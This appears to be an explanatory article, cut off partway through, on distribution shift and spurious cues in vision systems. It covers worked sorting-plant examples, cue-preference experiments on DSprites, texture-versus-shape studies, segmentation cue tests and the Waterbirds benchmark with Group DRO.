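# Distribution shift and spurious correlation in vision systems that separate objects in cluttered scenes

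## What a recogniser learns and what can change when it is put to use

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a vision system is trained on and the images it receives in use. A spurious correlation is a link in the training images between a class of object and a property that does not define that class. For example, most of the drinks cans in the training images may be red. A system that depends on such a link fails when a shift weakens that link. Both problems occur in systems that separate objects in cluttered scenes, where objects lie close together, overlap, hide one another or have lost their usual shape. Waste-sorting lines, weeding robots and security cameras work in such scenes.

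A recogniser is any trained model that predicts what an image contains. The three common kinds differ in how much detail they give. A classifier gives one label for the whole image, such as "can". *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes a detector's output as a list in which each entry has a rectangular box around a supposed object, a class label, and a score for the model's confidence in that label. A segmenter labels every pixel, which comes to about 2.3 million labels for each 1,928 by 1,208 pixel road-damage image in *M2S-RoAD* (2025).

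### How training rewards a cue

Ordinary training starts with images that people have labelled with the right answers. The model produces its own answer for each image, a formula called the loss turns the error into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the aim as finding the settings θ that give the smallest average of ℓ(θ; (x, y)) over the training set, where x is an image, y its label and ℓ the loss. This is usually called empirical risk minimisation. The loss doesn't depend on which features of the image the model used to reach its answer. If red predicts the label "can" in the training set, a model can lower its loss by responding to red, just as it can by responding to the metal rim.

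The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "cue" for any way images vary, such as in colour, shape or size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates core features, which belong to the class itself, from all other attributes. It calls a correlation spurious when an attribute is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. For a can, shape and material are core features, and redness is a spurious cue.

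Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a classifier can fit most of its training examples with the spurious cue alone, the loss on those examples flattens out and little pressure remains to learn the core features. The model then overfits to the few exceptions by memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, fit this account. Their network had to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. After ordinary training, it was at least 99.9% accurate on every combination of hair colour and gender in the training set. On new pictures, it was 94.8% accurate overall but 41.1% accurate on its worst combination, a gap that the training accuracy did not reveal.

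### Cans and cartons

Suppose a sorting plant, Plant A, photographs 500 cans and 500 cartons, one object per picture. In this set, 95% of the cans are red and the rest are white, while 95% of the cartons are white and the rest are red. A rule that uses only colour classifies every red object as a can and every white object as a carton. Plant B also has 500 of each, but half of its cans and half of its cartons are red.

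| Group | Plant A | Plant B | Answer of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cans | 475 | 250 | can (right) |
| White cans | 25 | 250 | carton (wrong) |
| Red cartons | 25 | 250 | can (wrong) |
| White cartons | 475 | 250 | carton (right) |
| Accuracy of the rule | 95% | 50% | |

At Plant A the rule classifies 950 of 1,000 objects correctly, but it gets every white can and every red carton wrong. Red cans and white cartons are the aligned groups, in which the cue agrees with the label, and white cans and red cartons are the counterfactual groups, in which it does not. At Plant B the counterfactual groups make up half the objects on the belt, and the rule does no better than chance.

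People use "coincides" in two different senses when they talk about colour. At Plant A, colour coincides with the label, which makes it a spurious cue. At Plant B, the colours of the two classes coincide with each other, so colour no longer separates them.

The remedy for a spurious cue is to break its link with the label during training. Engineers can photograph more white cans and red cartons, give the 50 exceptions more weight in the average loss, or recolour pictures at random. A model that relies on shape will then have a lower loss than one that relies on colour, provided the shape is visible in the pictures. Where two classes share a colour, no rebalancing will help. Even if engineers labelled a million new pictures at Plant B, the best rule based on colour alone would still score 50%. The system needs another property that differs between the classes, and if the camera cannot capture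 one, engineers need a closer view or a different sensor.

A formula from Yang and colleagues relates the two situations. They measure the effect of an attribute by dividing how common it is among members of a class with given core features by how common it is among all objects with those features. Suppose an object is so crushed that its shape fits a can and a carton equally well, and that crushed objects have the same colours as the rest. At Plant A, 95% of such cans are red and 50% of all such objects are red, so the ratio is 1.9, and redness raises the probability of "can" from 50% to 95%. At Plant B the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. For an intact object, whose shape is enough to identify it, the ratio is 1 at either plant. Using colour to classify crushed objects is therefore sound at Plant A, but it is an error to apply the ratio of 1.9 at Plant B or to intact objects.

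It also matters that the figure is 95% and not 100%. If every can at Plant A had been red and every carton white, the labels would not have shown whether the task was to sort by shape or by colour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this a diagonal dataset, in which a model can reach 100% accuracy in training with any of the cues that vary together. As *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) observes, such a dataset does not determine which cue the model uses, and experiments are needed to find out.

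### Kinds of shift

Statisticians describe each plant by a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives how often each image x occurs with each label y. Engineers train the model in one setting, called the source, and use it in another, called the target. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, an older name for distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distributions of training and test data. It lists six other names that researchers had given to the same idea, and the terminology is still not much more consistent.

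The joint distribution factors as P(y | x) P(x) or as P(x | y) P(y), and the classic kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- In covariate shift the mix of images P(x) changes, while the label that belongs to a given image, P(y | x), does not. Plant A fits yellower lamps, and a can in yellow light is still a can.
- In label shift, or prior probability shift, the class proportions P(y) change while each class looks as it did before. After a festival the belt carries 800 cans and 200 cartons.
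- In concept shift P(y | x) itself changes. The plant decides that foil-lined cartons now count as residual waste, and the same picture needs a new label.

The change from Plant A to Plant B is either concept shift or covariate shift, depending on what x stands for. It is not label shift, because half of the objects are cans at both plants. If x is colour alone, as it is for a recogniser that has discarded everything else, the change is concept shift. Half of the objects are red at both plants, so P(x) is the same, but the probability that a red object is a can falls from 95% to 50%. If x is the whole picture, the change is covariate shift, because a white can is a can at both plants and only the proportions differ. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, allow for both descriptions by letting x be either the raw input or the representation that a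 trained model computes from it. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) identifies concept shift as the closest classical category to a change in a correlation like this one between colour and class.

Chen and Xia also point out a gap in the classical scheme. Suppose Plant B receives blue cans and Plant A never had any. There is then no answer to whether the meaning of a blue object has changed between the plants, because Plant A has no labels for blue objects. Chen and Xia's own definition pairs each target image with nearby source images and compares the labels across the pairs.

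For vision systems, it is often more useful to ask what happened to a particular cue. In a correlation shift, the link between a cue and the label weakens, vanishes or reverses. A domain shift comes from a new place, season, camera or source of images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* illustrates both with a system that recognises office staff. A colleague who arrives in a party costume the system has never seen creates a domain shift. When she wears another colleague's jacket, the result is a correlation shift, because the system has learned to associate that jacket with its owner.

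Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned a similar distinction into numbers. They consider features z that do not determine the label. Features found in only one of the two settings produce what they call diversity shift, which accounts for much of what a new domain brings. Features found in both, but with different links to the label, produce correlation shift. With p for the source and q for the target, and with sums in place of their integrals, the size of the correlation shift is

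½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

and it runs from 0 to 1. For the two plants z is red or white, each with frequency 0.5 at both. For either colour the probabilities of "can" and "carton" each move by 0.45. The correlation shift is therefore 0.45, and the diversity shift is 0. If the colours had changed places, with 95% of Plant B's cans white and 95% of its cartons red, the correlation shift would be 0.9. If a fifth of Plant B's objects were blue, the blue ones would add a diversity shift of 0.1.

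The distinction matters in practice because Ye and colleagues found that most special training methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, ordinary training averaged 70.5%, and only one of fifteen special methods averaged more, at 71.1%. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division. However, real moves from one setting to another seldom involve only one kind of shift. A new plant has different lamps and may also have different brands of drink. For this reason, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) include hybrid cases in *WILDS*, a benchmark built from real shifts.

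Training images differ from the images a recogniser is later used on because different people took them, in different places and at different times. Photographers frame their subjects, industrial plants use different conveyor belts, and fields change with the season. Koh and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to collect a training set that spans every domain of interest. Labels also cost money. Outlining objects for *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a large set of photographs of everyday scenes, took over 22 worker hours per 1,000 outlines, or more than 55,000 hours for its 2.5 million objects.

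Clutter adds further difficulties. A COCO photograph contains 7.7 objects on average, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), and many of them are partly hidden. A can behind a carton may show a patch of red but no rim, which leaves colour as the only evidence, as with the crushed object at Plant A. Where two objects touch, the recogniser also has to find the boundary between them, and it may merge two cans into one or split one can into two. Neighbouring objects can also act as cues, since an object beside a plate is more likely to be a fork than a screwdriver.

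### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as a box marked "can" around a carton. A false negative is an object that the system missed, such as a can with no box around it. A carton labelled "can" therefore counts as both a false positive for cans and a false negative for cartons. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system found. If a detector draws 100 boxes marked "can", 90 of them are around cans, and the belt holds 120 cans, precision is 90% and recall is 75%.

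Predicted boxes and outlines are rarely exact, so scoring them requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the predicted and true regions share by the total area they cover. If a can fills 100 pixels and the segmenter marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. In terms of pixels, IoU is TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly marked, FP the number wrongly marked and FN the number missed. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over classes, so scores of 0.95 for the belt, 0.80 for cans and 0.35 for cartons give an mIoU of 0.70. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) calls mIoU the standard primary metric for segmentation because it accounts for both false positives and false negatives. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) explains that the usual version adds up pixels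 across the whole dataset before computing IoU. One can of 10,000 pixels near the camera therefore counts as much as a hundred distant cans of 100 pixels each. The paper proposes scores per image and per object instead.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). The scorer ranks all boxes of a class by confidence. A box counts as right if it has the correct label, overlaps a real object by enough, typically an IoU of at least 0.5, and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that object. Going down the ranking gives a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision of the class, and the mean over classes is the mAP. For example, if a picture holds two cans and the detector draws three boxes marked "can", which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when half the cans have been found and 2/3 when both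 have, so the average precision is 0.83. The IoU threshold matters when comparing published figures. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024), a guide to one of its chip tools, distinguishes mAP at a single threshold of 0.5 from the COCO version, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.72 meets the single threshold but only five of the ten.

Plain accuracy, the share of right answers, can hide a model's failures. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a test set with 99% negatives, on which a model that always answers "negative" scores 99% but finds no positives. Worst-group accuracy can reveal failures caused by spurious cues. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for every combination of label and cue, compute the accuracy in each and report the lowest. For the colour rule, it is 0% at both Plant A and Plant B. Raising worst-group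 accuracy is still the stated goal of work such as *Let Samples Speak* (2025).

However, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. At Plant A, for example, if engineers push a model to find all 25 white cans and it also mistakes one in ten of the 475 white cartons for cans, about 48 cartons join the 25 cans, and most of the white objects in the can bin are cartons. Someone also has to identify the cue before there are any groups to compare, which is easy at Plant A because anyone can see that the cans are red.

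## Coloured shapes: which cue a network picks when colour, size and shape all fit

At Plant A, 50 of the 1,000 objects are exceptions to the colour rule, so the training data contains some evidence against it. A diagonal dataset contains no exceptions, so its labels don't determine which cue a model will learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* describes a controlled experiment on this problem. The researchers trained networks on pictures in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then recombined the cues to find out which one each network used. They named the method after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can switch from one sorting rule to another.

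### The experiment

The pictures came from DSprites, a public set of computer-drawn images. Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows one plain figure, such as a square or an ellipse, on a black background. The set contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, or 737,280 images. The researchers added four colours, for a total of 2,949,120.

The main test used three labels and three values of each of four cues: colour, size, shape and orientation. Label 1 might go with small red triangles, label 2 with medium-sized green squares and label 3 with large blue ellipses, each with a different range of orientations. Position varied at random. The four cues allow 81 combinations, but the training set contained only three. The other 78 are called off-diagonal because their cues match different labels. A large red square, for example, has the colour of label 1,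 the shape of label 2 and the size of label 3, so the label a network gives it indicates which cue the network used.

To turn such answers into a score, the researchers defined an unbiased accuracy for each cue k:

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

Here L is the number of values per cue, K is the number of cues, X is an image with the cue values i_1 to i_K, and the sum runs over all L^K combinations. The researchers test the network on the same number of images of each of the 81 combinations and score its answers four times, each time treating a different cue as the correct label.

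A network that uses colour alone scores 100% on the colour key. Among the 27 combinations with the colour of class 1, the shapes of classes 1, 2 and 3 appear nine times each. The network answers "1" to all 27, so it gets nine right by the shape key. The same holds for the other two colours, so its shape score is 1/3. In general, with L labels, a model that relies wholly on one cue scores 1/L on every other cue. With three labels, a score of 33.3% therefore means that the cue had no influence on the answers.

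The researchers trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting values. The first was a feedforward network with five hidden layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The second was ResNet-20, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes relations between them. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer therefore scored 33.3% on each of the other cues, while ResNet-20 also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little from run to run.

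When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the preferred cue and the order of the remaining cues did not change. Breaking one cue's link with the label may therefore make a network rely on another cue. If the cans at Plant A were also smaller than the cartons, recolouring the pictures could produce a network that sorts by size.

The researchers repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of 33,488 photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal images. The researchers suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue, which the test could not rank because it ranks only the cues included in its design.

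An earlier experiment with simpler pictures gave a similar result. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) drew black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with two cues to the class. One cue was how a scatter of pixels was distributed across the image, and the other was a code of three small symbols, each a plus or a cross. After training on images with both cues, a network scored 96.17% on images with only the scatter and 33.26% on images with only the symbols, which is chance for three classes. The network reached 100% when trained on symbols alone, but this took 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter alone. When Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the training images the wrong scatter, the network learned both cues, scoring 85.01% on symbols and 77.38% on scatter.

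### Simple cues and abundant solutions

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* explains the order of the cues by the number of ways a network can use each one. Every setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and a solution is a point where the training error is almost zero. On diagonal data, some solutions use colour and others use orientation, and the two groups do not overlap. The researchers argue that colour-based solutions take up far more of the space, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

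To check this, the researchers needed examples of the rarer solutions, which ordinary training on diagonal data seldom produces. They made them by training ResNet-20 on all combinations, labelled by the cue they wanted the network to use. The loss stayed low over a wide, flat area around the colour-based solution, while the orientation-based solution lay in a narrow, steep valley. The researchers also moved the parameters away from each solution and trained again. Networks that started at the colour solution returned to colour even from far away, while those that started at a shape, scale or orientation solution switched to colour as the displacement grew. The researchers then joined a colour-based solution to an orientation-based one by a curve along which the training loss stayed near zero. Networks along this curve used colour until close to the orientation end.

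The researchers trace this abundance to simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute it in general, so the researchers substituted the size of the smallest ResNet-20 variant that could memorise the labels for a cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, since even the largest variant they tried failed. They combine these figures with an earlier theoretical result on networks whose parameters are drawn at random. The probability of obtaining a function f in this way has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the complexity K(f):

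p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. A simple function can therefore be common, whereas a complex one must be rare.

The order of complexity matches the order in which ResNet-20 used the cues, but with only four cues, a random ranking would match one time in 24. The test of displaced parameters puts shape ahead of scale, the reverse of their order in the main experiment. The bound concerns random parameters, while training moves them in a particular direction. The measure of complexity is how small a ResNet can be and still learn the cue, so the match partly restates the finding that networks rely on what is easiest for them to learn.

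### Why a strong cue holds back a weak one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) offers a different explanation, based on the course of training. It introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a situation in which one feature appears in every example of a class, a second appears in only some of them, and neither appears in the other class. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but a trained network is not highly confident about an example that has only the second. The gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter, comes mostly from examples that the model still gets wrong or is unsure of. As in Li and colleagues' account of spurious cues, once the model can classify most examples by the first feature, little gradient remains for learning the second.

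The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let there be two perfectly predictive features, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. The first is three times as strong, perhaps because it covers three times as many pixels. The loss on every example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = 3w₁ + w₂ measures how firmly the model gives the right answer. A training step of size η changes the weights by

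Δw₁ = 3η/(1 + e^m) and Δw₂ = η/(1 + e^m).

Both changes contain the same factor, so if the weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂. The first feature contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin and the second contributes w₂, so a strength ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 in the output. When the cues conflict, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the output is 9w₂ − w₂ = 8w₂. This is positive throughout training, so the stronger cue always determines the answer.

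When the margin m reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the factor 1/(1 + e^m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so training has almost stopped. The model gives a conflicting example a 98% probability of belonging to the stronger feature's class. For an example with only the weaker feature, it gives the correct class a probability of just 62%. Without the stronger feature, the weaker one would have needed a weight of 5, ten times as large, to produce the same margin. If the stronger feature has strength s instead of 3, the weaker feature's weight is m/(s² + 1), so at a given margin the model learns less about the weaker feature as s grows.

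*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a similar result for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. When two features are coupled during training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained several kinds of network on data in which all features were equally predictive, then scrambled some of the features. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.00.

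*Gradient Starvation* also tests ordinary training on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for training on greyscale images. This is limited evidence for starvation because 25% of the labels were wrong. Digit shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the training labels, so even a model with no bias towards strong features would have relied on colour, the better predictor.

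Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ is the network's raw outputs and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, the network cannot keep lowering its loss by responding more and more to the strong feature. Accuracy on the test digits rose to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but its colour-based answers were less confident, so digit shape could outweigh them. On the CelebA portraits, a variant of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. These gains may be hard to reproduce where the shift is unknown, because the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings for the digits and tuned four settings for the portraits.

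The same researchers note that starvation can also help when the dominant feature remains reliable in use, because a network that learns little else is less likely to overfit to accidental details.

In the worked example both cues are perfect, so every positive weighting fits the data and only the strength of the features decides between them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies cues that are sometimes wrong. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Linear models, such as logistic regression, showed little bias towards the more available feature. This makes sense, because exceptions raise the loss of a model that gives a strong cue too much weight. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, which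 grew with more layers. In one test the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong, and the networks were biased towards it. Feature strength alone therefore explains the result for perfect cues, but explaining it for imperfect cues also requires the nonlinearity of real networks.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) continues work on this theory, using an approximation of training called the neural tangent kernel to measure how available a shortcut is. The measure rises as the shortcut becomes more closely correlated with the label. When the data contain several shortcuts, however, it fails to detect one that the network learns later than the others. The explanations from abundant solutions and from gradients are compatible, and experiments on the coloured shapes cannot distinguish them, because colour is probably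 both the simplest cue and the quickest to learn.

### From one shape to photographs

A DSprites image contains one small object on a black background. Nothing touches or covers the object, so every lit pixel belongs to it. On a sorting belt, a recogniser has to work out which red pixels belong to which object before it can use colour. The experiment shows which cue networks use for an isolated object when colour, size and shape all predict the label perfectly, but colour may not dominate in cluttered scenes such as a belt, a field or a street.

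Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers demonstrate simplicity bias on partly artificial images, where features are easier to define. Hermann and colleagues made such images slightly more like cluttered scenes by placing a circle and a square in each one, without overlap. Each object's colour predicted the label, but the square's colour was more reliable. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18 relied on it too much. A large object may therefore influence a network's prediction more than a smaller one beside it, even when the label describes the smaller one.

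Real cues are also seldom perfect. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how often texture predicted the label, then tested networks on images in which texture and shape disagreed. With four classes and greyscale textures, 81.4% of answers followed shape when texture was no better than chance, and 2.6% did when texture was always right. In a test with ten digits, the share following shape fell from 55.1% with uninformative texture to 37.5% when texture was right 75% of the time, and to 0.5% when it was always right. Most of that drop came between 75% and 100%, which suggests that a minority of counterexamples in the training images can preserve much of a network's use of shape. The trend held within most of the models, but no ranking of model types held generally.

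### The dispute over texture

Texture is the most studied cue in photographs. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount that many researchers first assumed networks recognise objects by shape, as people do, but later experiments challenged this. Networks did poorly on silhouettes and outline drawings, and a network that could use only small patches of an image performed much like several standard networks.

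In the best-known test, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used a style-transfer program to give an object of one class the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People who saw each picture for a fifth of a second answered almost exclusively by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on the type of network. In a 2021 retest of 52 networks, some newer training methods brought results closer to people's, but even these networks followed texture substantially more than people did.

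Several groups have since questioned what the test measures. In the mixed images, the texture often fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, and this raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as special training on restyled images had on the original test. The change should have made little difference if the score measured a network's ability to recognise shape.

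Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. They smoothed surfaces while keeping edges to weaken texture, converted images to greyscale to weaken colour, and cut images into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape. A 3 by 3 grid disturbs the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local parts such as an ear or a wheel.

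| Share of original accuracy kept | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shapes in the images were broken up than when texture was weakened. Modern training reduced this dependence on local shape in the same type of network, and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, came closest to people. None of the image changes used in these tests isolates a cue completely. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling tiles introduces block-like artefacts, which could account for part of the accuracy lost when local shape was disrupted.

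They also found that the most important cue depends on the kind of image. The same type of network depended most on local shape in everyday photographs and more on colour in medical images. In satellite and aerial images, where fields and housing areas look like repeating patterns, it depended more on texture. A result from everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to which cue a recogniser will use in images of a conveyor belt or a crop.

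Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many images in the original conflict test are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all their classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images, each with one clear cue. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this set, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the old test. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two model families with much larger training sets, favoured shape. Among networks of the same type with different training, the more accurate ones used both cues more.

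These results do not simply overturn the 2019 finding, because the tests measure different things. Kim and colleagues present each cue by itself, which shows what a network can recognise. A conflict test shows which cue the network follows when two cues point to different answers, as can happen under correlation shift. The later work does undermine the idea that convolutional networks are biased towards texture whatever their training and data.

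### Segmenters that learned from one cue

All of these tests concern classifiers. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) studied segmenters and scenes with many objects. They used street photographs from 50 mostly German cities (Cityscapes), images from the CARLA driving simulator, and varied indoor and outdoor photographs (PASCAL Context). They trained a new model on each cue or combination of cues and measured how well it segmented the original images, rather than testing which cue a finished model uses.

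For colour alone, they limited the network to one pixel at a time. For texture, they cut patches of each class out of the photographs, stitched them into mosaics and filled random polygons with these, so that outlines gave no information about the class. For shape with colour, they smoothed surfaces up to the edges of objects. For shape alone, they used drawings from an automatic edge detector. The table gives the mIoU of their convolutional segmenters.

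| Cues in the training images | Cityscapes | CARLA | PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| All except hue and saturation (greyscale) | 64.2% | 75.7% | 45.4% |
| Shape and colour | 42.2% | 61.5% | 31.3% |
| Texture and colour | 20.1% | 56.5% | 17.8% |
| Edges only | 13.4% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3% | 15.6% | 4.9% |

Colour mattered little here, although it dominated among the coloured shapes. Removing hue and saturation lowered the score by one percentage point on Cityscapes and barely changed it on the other two sets. A street contains cars and buildings in many colours, so colour alone is a poor guide to class. Shape and colour together worked well without texture. A transformer segmenter scored higher than the convolutional one on most of the reduced sets of cues, but the cues ranked in nearly the same order for both.

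The low scores for edges partly reflect a severe domain shift, because those segmenters were trained on line drawings and tested on photographs. When Mütze and colleagues converted the test photographs to line drawings too, the score on Cityscapes rose from 13.4% to 55.8%, above the 48.5% that the model for shape and colour reached on smoothed images. Domain shift probably lowers the texture scores as well, since a mosaic of polygons looks nothing like a street, but there was no equivalent way to convert the test images for texture.

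Mütze and colleagues measured accuracy separately for pixels within four pixels of a boundary between classes and for pixels further inside. On Cityscapes, the model trained on shape and colour labelled 56.5% of the boundary pixels correctly, against 37.2% for the model trained on texture and colour. In the simulator, which reuses a small number of distinctive textures, the texture model was more accurate inside regions (89.8% against 82.6%) but far less accurate at boundaries (47.9% against 70.4%). It found most of each large stretch of road, while the shape model was better suited to small objects such as people. In a cluttered scene, objects overlap and partly hide one another, so more of the pixels lie near a boundary, and a segmenter that relies on texture is likely to make more errors than its accuracy on large, open surfaces would suggest.

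## Waterbirds: birds recognised by their background

In Waterbirds, the background is the spurious cue, whereas the coloured shapes stood on plain black, which gave the networks no information about the label. A classifier has to decide whether the bird in each picture is a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the training images, the scene behind the bird matches its class. Sagawa and colleagues created the benchmark for their 2019 work on worst-group accuracy, and it has become the most widely used test of remedies for a single spurious cue.

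### Making the pictures

The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs labelled by species, with each bird outlined pixel by pixel. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

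| Group | Training images | Answer of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

These counts appear in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). They add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report, and the size of the smallest group also matches. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same numbers but assigns them to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water.

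The background rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. Always predicting "landbird" would still get 76.8% right, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between water and land in the validation and test sets, so that the rare combinations had enough pictures for a reliable score. The background rule is right on only half of these pictures. But they weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, so the rule averages 95% even though its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Roder and Schweighofer count every test picture equally, so averages from different papers are hard to compare.

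In the original experiments, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 60.0% on its worst group, although it had fitted the training set perfectly. Two standard ways to prevent overfitting lowered worst-group accuracy further, to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large parameter values and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data. Average accuracy was still 95.7% and 93.8%, respectively. A network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the 4,555 images whose background matches the bird, so it comes close to classifying birds by background alone.

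Scores have risen since then. Ordinary training reached 74.9% on the worst group in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, and the best remedy tested in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reached 94.0%. Some of the remaining error comes from wrong labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Their method scored 90.8% with the original labels and 95.1% with corrected ones.

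### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues look for the settings θ that solve

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; (x, y)) | g]

where g runs over the four groups. Training only on whichever group is worst at each step proved unstable, so their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and changes the weights gradually. The weights always add up to 1. Each round has four steps:

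1. Draw a group g at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Compute the loss on the example and multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
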